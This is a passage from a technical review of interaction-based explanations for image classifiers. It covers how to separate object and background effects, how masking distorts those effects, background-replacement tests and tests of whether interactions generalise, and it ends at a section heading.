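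Some of the evidence comes from the example heatmaps of Sumiyasu and colleagues, which show animals such as a bittern, a tench and a spoonbill. MoXI's insertion maps mark both the animal and the background. Its deletion maps concentrate on the part of the animal that distinguishes the class, and mark less of the background than maps based on Shapley values or attention rollout. These observations come from a few pictures, and Sumiyasu and colleagues do not count how many of the selected patches lie on the object.

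The insertion maps suggest that a background patch raised the score faster than another patch of the animal would have. This is a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the classifier requires both the object and the background. With more patches of the animal visible, the classifier might have given the right answer without any background.

We would expect insertion and deletion maps to differ in this way if background patches are interchangeable. Suppose a duck is on a sea that covers five patches, and showing one or more of them adds 0.5 to the score once part of the duck is visible. During insertion, the first sea patch adds 0.5, which may be more than another patch of duck adds. During deletion, removing one sea patch doesn't lower the score, because four remain, so the search removes the duck's head instead. The network uses the sea the same way both times, so a deletion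 map without background is poor evidence that a classifier ignores the background.

A study of single pixels provides some numerical evidence. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions in vision transformers on 100 handwritten digits and 100 photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. For two pixels a and b, they calculated

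‖v(all) − v(all without a) − v(all without b) + v(all without both)‖ / ‖v(all)‖

Here v is the vector of outputs for all classes, and the bars mean the length of a vector. The expression inside the bars resembles the one MoXI uses for deletion, but taking its length removes the sign. The result therefore measures how strongly two pixels interact, but not whether the interaction helped the correct class.

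Singhvi and colleagues then sorted pixels into edges, foreground and background, and compared interactions between pairs the same distance apart. Edge pixels interacted more strongly with nearby foreground pixels than with nearby background or other edge pixels. As the distance grew, all the interactions weakened and the difference disappeared. The researchers suggest that the network uses the neighbouring foreground to locate the boundary.

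They also averaged each pixel's interactions with its neighbours up to two pixels away. The average was lowest for edge pixels and, within the object, rose with distance from the edge. Their explanation is that a changed pixel near an edge blends in like an image compression flaw, while one in the middle of a plain surface can look like a new feature.

Masking pixels can itself create an interaction. In one photograph of a skunk, changing either of two pixels to the baseline value, here black, made the network answer "mouse", but changing both made it answer "skunk" again. Singhvi and colleagues think that a single black pixel on the fur looked like an eye. If we count "skunk" as 1 and "mouse" as 0, the expression inside the bars is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, a large interaction. Their main experiments used average colours, and they report that black gave similar results.

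The study provides little evidence about interactions between an object and its background, such as a dog and a lawn. Every comparison of pairs involved at least one edge pixel, and an interaction between two single pixels cannot show whether a network combines the whole object with the whole background.

Averages over datasets show that both the object and the background carry information. According to *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), classifiers lose about 12 to 16 percentage points of accuracy when only the object is left on a neutral surface, and still reach 13.3% accuracy on average when only the background is left. Subtracting these percentages does not give the mixed effect, because accuracy counts correct answers and the mix of effects can differ between photographs.

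A study that counted sorted interactions would also need to allow for chance. Five object regions and five background regions form 31 object-only groups, 31 background-only groups and 961 mixed ones, so 94% of randomly chosen groups would be mixed. Among pairs alone, 25 out of 45, or 56%, are mixed, and single regions cannot be mixed. If half of all salient pairs were mixed, the network would therefore be combining object and background slightly less often than chance. The result would be easier to interpret if the study compared groups of the same order and added up their effects as well as counting them.

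### Cases that are hard to sort

In a real photograph, the dog's outline runs through the middle of many patches, not between regions as in the example. Suppose one patch contains both the body and the grass, and the list has effects of 1.0 for the head, 1.5 for this patch and 1.0 for the interaction between them. If the experimenter counts the patch as dog, all 3.5 is object-only. If it counts as background, 1.0 is object-only, 1.5 is background-only and 1.0 is mixed. The share of the score that involves the background is therefore either zero or 71%, depending on how the experimenter labels this patch.

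Patches that contain both object and background are common on a coarse grid. Take a square object 120 pixels wide that starts 20 pixels from the top and left edges of the photograph. With blocks 40 pixels wide, roughly the size that Zhang and colleagues used, the object touches 16 blocks, and 12 of them also contain background. With the 16-pixel patches of a standard vision transformer, it touches 64 patches, and 28 of them also contain background. Smaller patches reduce the problem but require much more computation.

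An experimenter can also cut each shared patch in two along the dog's outline. If eight of ten patches cross the outline, this gives 18 regions and 262,144 runs instead of 1,024. Cutting also introduces a new error, because painting over the dog then leaves a dog-shaped patch of grey on the lawn, which the network may recognise. If this silhouette added 0.3 to the score, the background-only total would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the mixed total would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Hiding a rectangle around the dog avoids the silhouette but also hides some of the lawn.

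Cutting more accurately doesn't help with shadows and reflections, because the mask records only where a pixel is, and a pixel can provide information about something outside its region. A dog's shadow lies on the lawn, outside the mask, but it is there only because of the dog. If a network combines the legs with the shadow, the sorting labels the effect as mixed, even if the network would respond in the same way to a shadow on concrete. A duck's reflection would likewise count as water. The background can also affect pixels inside the mask, as when grass gives white fur a green tint. Making the shadow a separate region at least keeps its effects apart from those of the lawn.

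Removing a cue such as a shadow from a photograph without changing anything else is difficult. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which traces a visual cue's influence through a classifier's layers, compares each image with a copy that has the cue removed. It excludes pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content substantially or left obvious traces of editing. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the results then apply only to cues that software can remove neatly, and it may often be unable to do that with shadows.

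Separating the object from the background also requires deciding how to label other objects in the image. *Inference Dynamics* treats an object alongside the main one as a different kind of cue from a background region. In a photograph of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat, Sumiyasu and colleagues explained each class in turn. MoXI marked the dog's face for "bull mastiff", and the cat's face and body for "tiger cat". When the class is "tiger cat", the dog is part of the background and lowers the score. The mask therefore has to match the class being explained, and background effects can be negative. A leash or a person beside the dog could have a separate label, so that its effects are not counted as evidence about the lawn.

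Some classes, such as seashores, have no object to mask. The sand, sea and sky all belong to the scene, so it makes no sense to ask how much the background contributes. The experimenter can still sort interactions by material, for example into effects within the sand and effects between sand and sea. A similar difficulty arises in Li and Zhang's bird experiment, in which the network had to tell birds from pieces of background cropped around them, because the background is the correct content of the second class.

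Even a correct label describes only where the evidence lies, not whether it is a shortcut. In the test with blue birds and red backgrounds, the shortcut colour was on the bird, so a sorted list would have shown the colour's effects as object-only. Background effects are not always faults either, since surroundings can be real evidence about what an object is.

Finally, the mask can be wrong. If it is too large and covers the grass, the whole 3.5 counts as object-only, and the result no longer shows that the classifier uses the grass. If it is too small and leaves out the dog's head, only 0.5 is object-only, 1.2 is background-only and 1.8 is mixed, so a classifier that relies mostly on the dog seems to depend on its surroundings.

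A larger mask can also look better in a test of faithfulness. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) tested a network that recognises how a photograph is composed, and hid the areas that people had marked as evidence. This lowered the network's score much more than hiding random areas of the same size, but only about half as much as hiding the full image. Masks from a segmentation network lowered the score more than the human masks did, although they matched the human masks less well. Choosing the mask that lowers the score most would therefore favour masks that include too much background. A safer check is to move the outline inwards and outwards by a few pixels, repeat the four runs, and report how much the three totals change.

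## Do experiments that change the background confirm the separation?

Sorting the interactions in the dog photograph gives 2.5 to the dog alone, 0.2 to the lawn alone and 0.8 to the two together. All three figures come from images with hidden regions. A more independent test is to keep the dog, replace the background and compare the change in score with the change predicted from the list of interactions.

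Let O, B and M be the object-only, background-only and mixed totals in the original photograph, and let B′ and M′ be the totals that the new background brings. Relative to the fully masked image, the scores are:

original background: O + B + M

new background: O + B′ + M′

The change is therefore (B′ + M′) − (B + M). The list for the original photograph gives B + M, which is 1.0 for the lawn, but not B′ + M′ for the new background. On a background with no evidence for or against "dog", the score should fall from 3.5 to 2.5. On a beach that lowers the "dog" score by 0.3, it should fall to 2.2. The extra 0.3 would come from the beach and not from an error in the list, so an experimenter needs either many backgrounds or one with a known effect.

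### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced ImageNet-9, a collection of edited photographs for testing how much classifiers use backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and cut out the objects with a segmentation algorithm. Three of their test sets keep the object and change the background.

| Test set | Background |
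|---|---|
| Only-FG | Black |
| Mixed-Same | From a random photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | From a random photograph of any class |

Only-FG is in effect masking with a black baseline, so it has the same weaknesses as other masking. In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised an insect when shown only the background, but not when shown the insect on black. The mixed sets are a more independent test because every pixel comes from a photograph.

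The main measure is the gap in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 percentage points. The same architecture trained only on the nine broad classes scored 89.9% and 75.6%, a gap of 14.3 points. Across ten networks, all from 2020 or earlier, the gap ranged from 6 to 22 points.

Mixed-Same controls for the effect of editing the photographs. The first ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the unedited photographs correctly, and its accuracy fell by 13.9 points even when the new background came from the right class. Cutting and pasting probably caused part of this loss, and the mismatch between an object and a background from another photograph may have caused the rest. Without Mixed-Same, the whole 19.9-point drop from the unedited photographs to Mixed-Rand would have seemed to come from the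 background's class.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the answers photograph by photograph. For about 35% of the photographs, a network classified the full image correctly but was wrong when the object was placed on a random background, and they concluded that these photographs require their backgrounds. For some of them, the network was also wrong when it saw only the background, so it needed both. This doesn't establish a mixed interaction, because an additive classifier can produce the same pattern. If the object adds 2 to the correct class's score, the background adds 1, and the classifier chooses that class only when the score is above 2.5, then neither is enough alone, although they have no joint effect.

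In a worst-case test, a search through many backgrounds found at least one that made the network predict the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. The most misleading insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

### Which background suits which object?

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* tests 40 ImageNet classifiers of widely varying accuracy. The study pastes eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, with 100 composites for each of the 64 combinations. It uses twenty of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, the one-to-one assignment of backgrounds to objects on which they were least accurate. It then tests the other twenty on this pairing with new photographs.

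As a control, the study first pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Fourteen of the twenty classifiers passed, and their average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Blurring or trimming the edges of the cut-outs left the drop between 6 and 7 points, so rough edges are unlikely to explain it.

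The results for individual combinations are more informative about interactions. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on plain grey, averaged over the twenty classifiers that selected the pairing.

| Object | Sky | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

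Building backgrounds are worse than sea backgrounds for recognizing airplanes but better for recognizing trucks. The rarity of airplanes near buildings does not fully explain this, since 37% of the airplane photographs in the source collection also show a building. The difference may reflect a joint effect of object and background, because a background that only added its own contribution should affect both objects in the same way.

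But the rows are for different classes. Buildings might raise the score for "bus" and lower the score for "airplane" whether or not an airplane is present, which would be a background-only effect. Accuracy on composites is not enough to distinguish this from a mixed effect. Doing so requires measuring the score for one class on the same backgrounds with and without the object.

### Removing a background and replacing it

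An explanation can be right about the original background and still fail to predict the effect of a new one. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a comparison of a diffusion classifier with OpenCLIP, which matches images to text directly, on 20 ImageNet classes. A diffusion classifier adds noise to a photograph, uses an image generator to estimate that noise once for each candidate class name, and picks the name with the smallest error.

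| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |

When the background was removed, the diffusion classifier lost 10.1 points and OpenCLIP lost only 0.4. Fathi and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

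OpenCLIP lost 7.4 points when the new background had a conflicting texture, although it seems to ignore backgrounds if we look only at the second row. (Fathi and colleagues put the loss at about 2 points in their summary, but their table gives 5.5 for colour and 7.4 for texture.) In the notation above, B + M can be close to zero for the original background while B′ + M′ is strongly negative for another. A list with no background effects therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will work well in a different scene.

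### The background without the object

In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) tested the background-only part. They trained four convolutional networks on each of eight plant datasets, most of them agricultural. They then cut five 20-by-20-pixel patches from every test image, four from the corners and one from the centre, and enlarged them to the networks' input size. On these patches, the networks did better than uniform guessing for six of the eight datasets. On WeedCrop, which separates crops from weeds, average accuracy was 92.2% on full images and 91.1% on patches.

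Much of this comes from unequal class sizes. A network that assigns every unfamiliar patch to the most common class can reach high accuracy without using the background. When Dalal and colleagues used equal numbers of images per class, two of the four networks fell to chance (50%) on WeedCrop. On DeepWeeds, a dataset of nine categories, patch accuracy fell from 51.7% to near the chance level of 11.1%. On OpenSprayer, another two-class weed dataset, all four networks stayed above chance, so its patches carry information about the class. Some of that information could come from the plants, especially in the centre patches.

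An interaction list would be less vulnerable to the problem in DeepWeeds. A network that favours the most common class regardless of the image will usually favour it for the fully masked image too, so the list counts this bias in the constant v(none) rather than as a background effect.

### The spider and the web

All these studies edit images, and the edit itself can change the score, as happened with the blacked-out brain scan. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, traced this effect in a photograph of a garden spider on its web. Both "garden spider" and "spider web" are ImageNet classes.

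The network was a ResNet-50. Its last layers hold a grid of 7 by 7 positions, and it averages the features over the grid before calculating class scores. The final calculation is linear, so applying it to each position first and averaging afterwards gives the same result:

score of the image = (1/49) × Σ (score at each position)

This shows which class each part of the photograph favours. Karjauv compared four versions of the image.

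| Version | Nearby web patches |
|---|---|
| Original | "Spider web" |
| Spider covered by a mask | Some switch to "garden spider" |
| Spider replaced by web, using a generative image editor | "Spider web" |
| Edited image with the same mask added | Some switch to "garden spider" |

In the third version, the spider is also absent, but the web patches do not switch, and the mask brings "garden spider" back. This contradicts what one would probably conclude from the first two versions alone, that the network treats a web as evidence for a spider and relies on it once the spider is gone.

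The fourth version shows only that the third result is unlikely to come from changes the editor made outside the mask. Generative editors can make such changes, for instance by tidying up the web. If the editor had changed only the pixels under the mask, the second and fourth images would be identical and the result would have to return.

Masks of other solid colours caused the same switch. Karjauv suggests that the positions next to the mask respond to its unnatural border, since each position in a convolutional network also takes in its surroundings. The cause is not settled, and other possibilities include the way the final layer separates the two classes. A mask may also give the network different information from an empty web. A person who saw a web with a black patch in the middle might well guess that the patch hides a spider.

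This is one photograph, and the network classified the whole image as "garden spider" both with and without the mask. Across the ImageNet validation set, covering the object usually made ResNet-50 less likely to predict the object's class in the background. The share of photographs with at least one background position where it predicted that class fell from 34.5% to 28.7%. For garden spiders the share rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, and for jacamars, a family of tropical birds, from 33.3% to 71.8%. These are the two largest increases of any class, so they are not typical, and nobody has checked whether the mask or the habitat caused the increase for jacamars.

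### What a mask does to the interactions

Any change a mask causes in the scores carries over into the effects. A high R² on the masked states does not rule out such changes, because R² compares the list with the same altered scores.

Suppose a network raises the score by e wherever a hidden region borders a visible one. Regions A and B are neighbours and have no real effect. With both hidden or both visible there is no border, so v(none) = v(AB) = 0. With only one visible there is a border, so v(A) = v(B) = e. The interaction is

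I(AB) = 0 − e − e + 0 = −2e

The list then includes an effect of e for each region and a joint effect of −2e, all unrelated to the content of the photograph. If e were 0.1 along the border between the dog's body and the grass, the body's effect would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and the grass's from 0.2 to 0.3, while their joint effect would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, leaving the total at 3.5. Wherever regions follow the object's outline, this border effect distorts the mixed interactions that are supposed to connect object and background.

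The spider case would affect the scores in the same way. If five of the 49 positions each gained 2 points for "garden spider", the masked image's score would rise by 10/49, or about 0.2.

### Four ways to fill the gap

Filling a masked region with the average colour makes it less conspicuous where its surroundings are already close to that average. The result is still a flat patch with a border, and the spider result suggests that the flatness and border can matter more than the colour. An easy check is to repeat the measurement with different fillings. *How Far Is Too Far?* places cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise in which, as in natural photographs, coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. An effect that appears on all three backgrounds is unlikely to depend on one filling, although all three could produce the same artefact at the object's edge.

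*Masking features* instead of pixels avoids painting a patch into the photograph, but the fixed vector that Zhang and colleagues insert may be as unusual an input for the later layers as a grey square is for the first. One remedy is to take the replacement features from a matched image. *Inference Dynamics* does this with birds on land or water backgrounds and with cars in city or country scenes. One layer at a time, it takes the features at the cue's location from a cue-free copy of the image and inserts them into the run on the original.

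In early layers, this has nearly the same effect as removing the cue from the photograph. In later layers it stops working, because information about the cue has spread to other positions. In 86% to 93% of cases, the transfer eventually reproduced at most 20% of the effect for three layers in a row. This typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network, around the seventh or eighth of a transformer's twelve blocks. (The cue is still in the photograph in this test, although the paper's title describes classifiers as still using cues "after they are removed".) Feature masking therefore has to happen early, as it does in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

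*Inpainting*, which fills the gap with plausible new content, removed the false "garden spider" labels. It works less well for long lists of interactions. If half of a dog's face is hidden, a good inpainting model may draw it back, so the region is never really absent and its effect shrinks towards zero. The model can also add new evidence. In Fathi and colleagues' experiment, backgrounds regenerated from the class name raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy above its level on the original photographs. Ten regions would require about a thousand inpainted images per photograph, and random differences between these images would add noise, which the alternating sums amplify.

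*Donor backgrounds*, taken from other photographs, have natural textures and no flat patches, but they add evidence of their own, as the airplanes on buildings show. Averaging over many donors reduces the influence of any one of them, though the result then measures what this lawn adds compared with a typical background, not compared with no information. Pasting also causes errors, which is why six of the twenty classifiers failed the control in the pairing study. Donors can replace only the background, so an experimenter still needs one of the other methods to hide the dog's head.

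### A direct comparison

The background studies above report accuracies or class labels, and the earlier tests of interaction lists use masked versions of the same photograph. Neither shows whether a photograph's background and mixed totals predict how the classifier's output changes with a new background. Testing this would require computing the totals and changing the background for the same images, and measuring the log odds of one class rather than accuracy.

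The experimenter would first paste each object back onto its own surroundings, so that every image has been edited in the same way, and then paste each object onto the same set of perhaps 50 donor backgrounds. If the donors' own contributions had a standard deviation of 1.0, their average over 50 backgrounds would have a standard error of about 0.14, small enough to detect an effect like the lawn's 1.0. A photograph whose B + M is larger by 1 should lose about 1 more.

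The test should also include an importance map as a competitor, because the two explanations make different predictions for the dog photograph.

| Replace the lawn with a neutral background | Interaction list | Importance map |
|---|---|---|
| Dog present | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Dog absent | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The mixed effect can even be checked without a mask. Two donor photographs, for example of a beach and a snowfield, already exist without a dog. The experimenter only needs to paste the same dog into both:

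M(beach) − M(snow) = v(dog on beach) − v(dog on snow) − v(beach) + v(snow)

The dog's own effect, the background-only effects, and any pasting error that is the same on both backgrounds cancel. The experimenter would then calculate the usual masked lists for the two composites and check whether their mixed totals differ by the same amount. If they do not, border effects are one possible cause.

A network that hardly uses backgrounds would make a good control. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds are unrelated to the class. It reached only about 15% accuracy on backgrounds alone, where guessing gives 11%, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across the five test sets that contained the correct object. The list for such a network should have small background-only and mixed totals, and large ones would suggest a problem with the masks.

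## When does a revealed interaction count as reliable?

Suppose the background experiments confirm the list for the dog photograph, and the classifier does add 0.8 to the score when the dog's body and the grass are both visible. Someone who depends on the classifier still doesn't know whether that is good. A "reliable" interaction can mean one that the network uses, one that will keep predicting the class on new images, or one that a competent person would accept as a reason for the answer. An interaction can meet one of these criteria but not another.

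Suppose a picture agency supplied many of the horse photographs in a training set and printed its logo across each animal's flank. A network may then learn a joint effect between the horse's head and the logo. The effect disappears in photographs from other sources, which have no logo. Yet an object mask would classify the interaction as object-only, which makes it seem reliable, because both regions lie on the horse. The water around a duck lies outside the object mask, but most of the ducks that people photograph next year will also be on or near water, so an interaction between the duck and the water may still hold in new photographs.

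| Interaction | Does the network use it? | Will it predict the class on new images? | Would a person accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head and a logo on its flank | Yes | Only on the agency's photographs | No |
| Duck and water | Yes | Usually | Depends on the task |
| Six patches of one dog's unusual markings | Yes | No | Probably |
| Mane and hooves, in a network that ignores hooves | No | The combination would | Yes |

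Masked states and changed backgrounds provide evidence only about the first claim, because running a network on more versions of one photograph cannot show what future photographs will contain.

### Testing with a second network

Zhou and colleagues treated an interaction as generalisable if it appeared often in both training and test images and consistently favoured the same class. Checking this for one interaction means searching many test images for it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, proposed a cheaper test that keeps the photograph and changes the network. They train a second network on the test data and compute both networks' interactions for the same image. A salient interaction of the first network counts as generalisable if

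|I₂(S)| > τ and I₁(S) × I₂(S) > 0

Here I₁(S) and I₂(S) are the effects of the group S in the first and second network, and τ is the threshold for a salient effect. The second condition requires the two effects to have the same sign. For example, say τ is 0.07 and the group made up of the body and the grass has an effect of 0.8 in the first network. The interaction passes if the effect in the second network is 0.3, and fails if it is 0.05 (below the threshold) or −0.3 (the opposite sign).

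Zhang and colleagues applied the test to Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They split its training set in half and trained one VGG-16 on each half. They then calculated what share of the first network's summed salient effects came from interactions that passed.

| Salient effects | Share that generalises |
|---|---|
| Order one (single regions) | Over 70% |
| Order six | 32.75% |
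| All positive effects | 42.7% |
| All negative effects | 31.6% |

More than half of the positive effect therefore failed the test. The test is also lenient about effect size, because an effect of 0.8 in the first network counts in full even if the effect in the second is only 0.08.

Single regions, which involve no joint effect, pass most often, perhaps partly because there are so few of them. With ten regions, most single regions probably matter to any network that recognises the class. If nine of the ten have salient positive effects in the second network, a randomly chosen positive effect of a single region has a 90% chance of passing. At order six there are 210 groups and 420 possible AND and OR effects. If 40 of these are salient in the second network and half of the 40 are positive, a random positive effect has about a 5% chance of passing, which would put the observed 32.75% well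 above chance.

The gap between positive and negative effects may have a similar cause. If two thirds of the second network's salient effects are positive, a random positive effect would match one of them by chance twice as often as a random negative effect would. Comparing the share of matched effects for each sign with the share expected by chance would show how much of the gap chance doesn't explain.

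Fitting two networks separately makes them look less alike than they are, because separate fits are unstable, while a joint fit like that of Chen and colleagues makes them look more alike.

### How training changes the interactions

These percentages come from networks trained for 256 epochs, or passes through the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues found that after only 8 epochs, most of the effect came from single regions and pairs, which already generalised well. Higher-order effects were much weaker. The length of training therefore affects how far a network's list of interactions can be trusted.

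Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, describe training as two phases. Before training, the network's parameters are random and its interactions are mostly of medium order. In the first phase, the medium- and high-order interactions shrink towards zero and the low-order ones grow. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of increasingly high order. The second phase starts when the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) on test data begins to rise above the loss on training data, the usual sign of overfitting. They observed this pattern in several kinds of network, with photographs, text and three-dimensional objects.

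Medium orders dominate at the start largely because there are more groups of medium size. Ten regions form 10 groups of one, 45 pairs, 252 groups of five and 10 groups of nine. If every group has a random effect of about the same typical size, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of groups, so it peaks at order five. If the masked scores were independent random numbers instead, AND effects would grow with order because they combine more scores, but the peak would only move to order six.

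He and colleagues divide the same process into three phases. After the initial clean-up, the network learns more complex interactions while its test loss falls more and more slowly. The gap between training and test loss keeps widening only in the third phase, when the test loss may also rise. On this account, the network learns some of the more complex interactions while it is still improving on new images, so a high order alone isn't enough reason to reject an interaction.

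He and colleagues go further and call non-generalisable interactions the direct cause of the gap between training and test loss. The timing is consistent with this claim, but the interaction effects add up to the network's score by construction, so any change that makes the network overfit must also change some of those effects. To establish a cause, an experimenter would have to suppress the high-order interactions during training and see whether the gap closes.

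### Distributions over orders

If simple and complex interactions generalise differently, the total strength of interactions at each order might show how much of a network's list is unreliable. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that generalisable interactions get weaker as the order rises, while non-generalisable ones are weak at low and high orders and strongest at middle orders.

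For the spindle, they use a version of the group count above:

strength at order m = β × C(αn, m)

Here n is the number of regions, C(αn, m) is the number of ways to choose m regions out of αn, β sets the overall size, and α allows for a network in which not all regions interact. With ten regions, the peak is at order five when α = 1. It moves to order three when α = 0.6, because the groups are then drawn from six regions (6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 groups for orders one to six). When αn is not a whole number, C(αn, m) is calculated with a standard extension of the factorial. Positive and negative effects have the same strength in this model, so they largely cancel.

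The decaying part is based on the result that random noise during training weakens high-order interactions more than low-order ones. As a rough analogy, suppose noise spoils each region independently with a probability of 10%. An AND effect that needs one region then survives 90% of the time, and one that needs six regions survives 53% of the time.

To test the spindle, Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of trained networks. In another experiment, they instead changed the photographs with adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes calculated to shift the output. In both cases, the change in the interactions had a spindle shape, and stronger disturbances made it larger. They then split each network's totals into a decaying part and a spindle. The spindle grew with the disturbance, while the decaying part stayed about the same.

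These experiments are good evidence that random damage produces a spindle. They are weaker evidence about the interactions an undamaged network learns from its data, because they assume, without testing on new images, that whatever the noise adds does not generalise. The split also has four adjustable numbers to match 20 totals (two signs for each of ten orders), so a close fit is not very surprising.

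Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory describes a general trend and cannot be used to tell whether a particular interaction generalises. For example, the logo on the horse covers one or two patches, so its effect has order one or two, and anyone who trusted low-order interactions would accept this shortcut. Many shortcuts are this simple, which is partly why networks learn them so easily.

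### Confusing samples

Overfitting does not affect every photograph equally. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, found that complex interactions with cancelling effects appear on only some images, which they call confusing samples. Their measure is the average order of an image's interactions, weighted by strength:

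average order = Σ (order × total absolute effect at that order) / Σ (total absolute effect at that order)

The dog photograph has effects totaling 1.7 at order one and 1.8 at order two, so its average order is 5.3/3.5, or about 1.5. A photograph with ten regions could have the same effects plus ten order-five effects of +0.2 and ten of −0.2. Its average order would be 3.4, but its score would still be 3.5, so the two photographs could not be told apart by score alone.

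Some confusing samples are also hard samples, the images on which a network makes its largest errors, but other hard samples have few interactions. A network can classify a confusing sample with high confidence if the sample also has enough simple interactions. High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the list of interactions is free of high-order effects that cancel each other.

Which images are confusing depends heavily on the training run. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared each image's average order between pairs of networks with similar accuracy. When the early layers differed, most images had very different average orders in the two networks, even if the networks had the same architecture and training data. When two networks shared the parameters of just their first layer, their confusing samples became similar, even though each network had trained on a different set of 1,000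 images.

The claim that the sets of confusing samples are completely different is stronger than a scatter plot can support without a measure of their overlap. If the finding holds, though, it complicates the second-network test. An interaction might fail because it doesn't generalise, or because the photograph is confusing for one of the two networks. Training several second networks from different random starting points would help separate these explanations.

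### Networks that share a shortcut

He and colleagues acknowledge that the second-network test assumes the second network has captured the patterns in its training data. A poorly trained second network may miss a genuine pattern, causing a good interaction to fail the test. Even a well-trained one can learn the same shortcut as the first network, which lets a bad interaction pass.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 horse photographs carry the agency's logo. A random split into halves puts about 200 of them in each half, and between 185 and 215 in 95% of splits. Both networks can learn the logo equally well, so its interaction with the horse's head passes. The result is correct for new photographs from the same collection, where the logo does predict "horse", but it provides no information about photographs from other sources.

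A more demanding test would split the data by source, such as photographer, country or hospital, instead of at random. The logo would then appear in only one half, so interactions involving it would fail the test. Some good interactions would fail too. For example, a network trained only on sled dogs might learn a useful interaction between fur and harness that a network trained on pet dogs would be unlikely to learn.

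There is some evidence that networks can agree because they share a poor cue. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained six types of network to predict how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated images. People's authenticity ratings correlated closely with their ratings of image quality (0.84), so a network could do well by tracking quality alone. VGG-16 and VGG-19 did roughly that. After the researchers removed what quality could explain, these two networks' predictions had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.03 with the authenticity ratings, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four.

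Re Depaolini and Hasson then compared importance maps, including maps made by masking small squares of the image. These masking maps had correlations near zero on average between networks of different types. The only exception was the pair of VGG networks, at 0.35, and these were the two networks that relied on quality. Their similar design may also explain the agreement, but the agreement didn't show that they had learned the right cue.

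Good predictions don't determine the explanation either. Two of the other networks, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, predicted the ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62, but their masking maps had little in common. Maps from retrained versions of the same type of network agreed much better, partly because only a small final part was retrained each time. These maps showed importance for ratings, so the numbers don't apply to lists of interactions for classes. But Zhang and colleagues used VGG-16 for both halves of Tiny-ImageNet, so some of the interactions that passed may be specific to that architecture.

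### Would a person accept the interaction?

It takes a person who knows what a horse is to establish that a logo is a bad reason to call an animal a horse, however many extra networks are used. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) presents a way to collect such knowledge for language models that predict legal judgments. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sort every phrase in a case into one of three groups, and the method uses these labels to separate reliable interaction effects from unreliable ones.

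Relevant phrases are the direct reason for the judgment. In one case, the judgment on a defendant called Andy is "Assault", and the relevant phrases are "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured". Forbidden phrases are sensitive but misleading, such as those that describe the wrong defendant. All other phrases are irrelevant. A model can reach the correct judgment while relying partly on what somebody else did, and its accuracy would not show this.

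For images, the corresponding labels could be object, context and artefact, with artefacts including logos, borders and rulers beside a skin lesion. Annotators could label the regions before anyone computes the interactions, so that the results don't influence their labels. An AND interaction that includes an artefact should count as unacceptable even if its other regions are on the object, because the effect occurs only when the artefact is present. An OR interaction such as "head or logo" is also suspect, because the logo alone can trigger it.

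Context is harder to handle than the irrelevant phrases, which should make no difference to a judgment, because context can be real evidence, as water is that a bird is a duck. Whether a classifier should rely on that evidence depends on its task. Relying on water may do little harm in a survey of birds on a lake, but a system that has to find lost dogs in any surroundings should not need a lawn in the picture to recognize a dog. The annotators would therefore need a description of the task as well as the photograph.

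Region labels also miss shortcuts on the object itself, such as the colour in Li and Zhang's test with blue birds. To catch these, annotators would need to see how the effect changes when someone alters the colour but keeps the shape. The sign of the effect also matters, because if a clearly visible dog's nose lowered the score for "dog", the region would be relevant but few people would accept the effect. Annotators will sometimes disagree, for instance about a shadow, so a study should have several people label each image and report how often they agree.

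### Sensible explanations and changed behaviour

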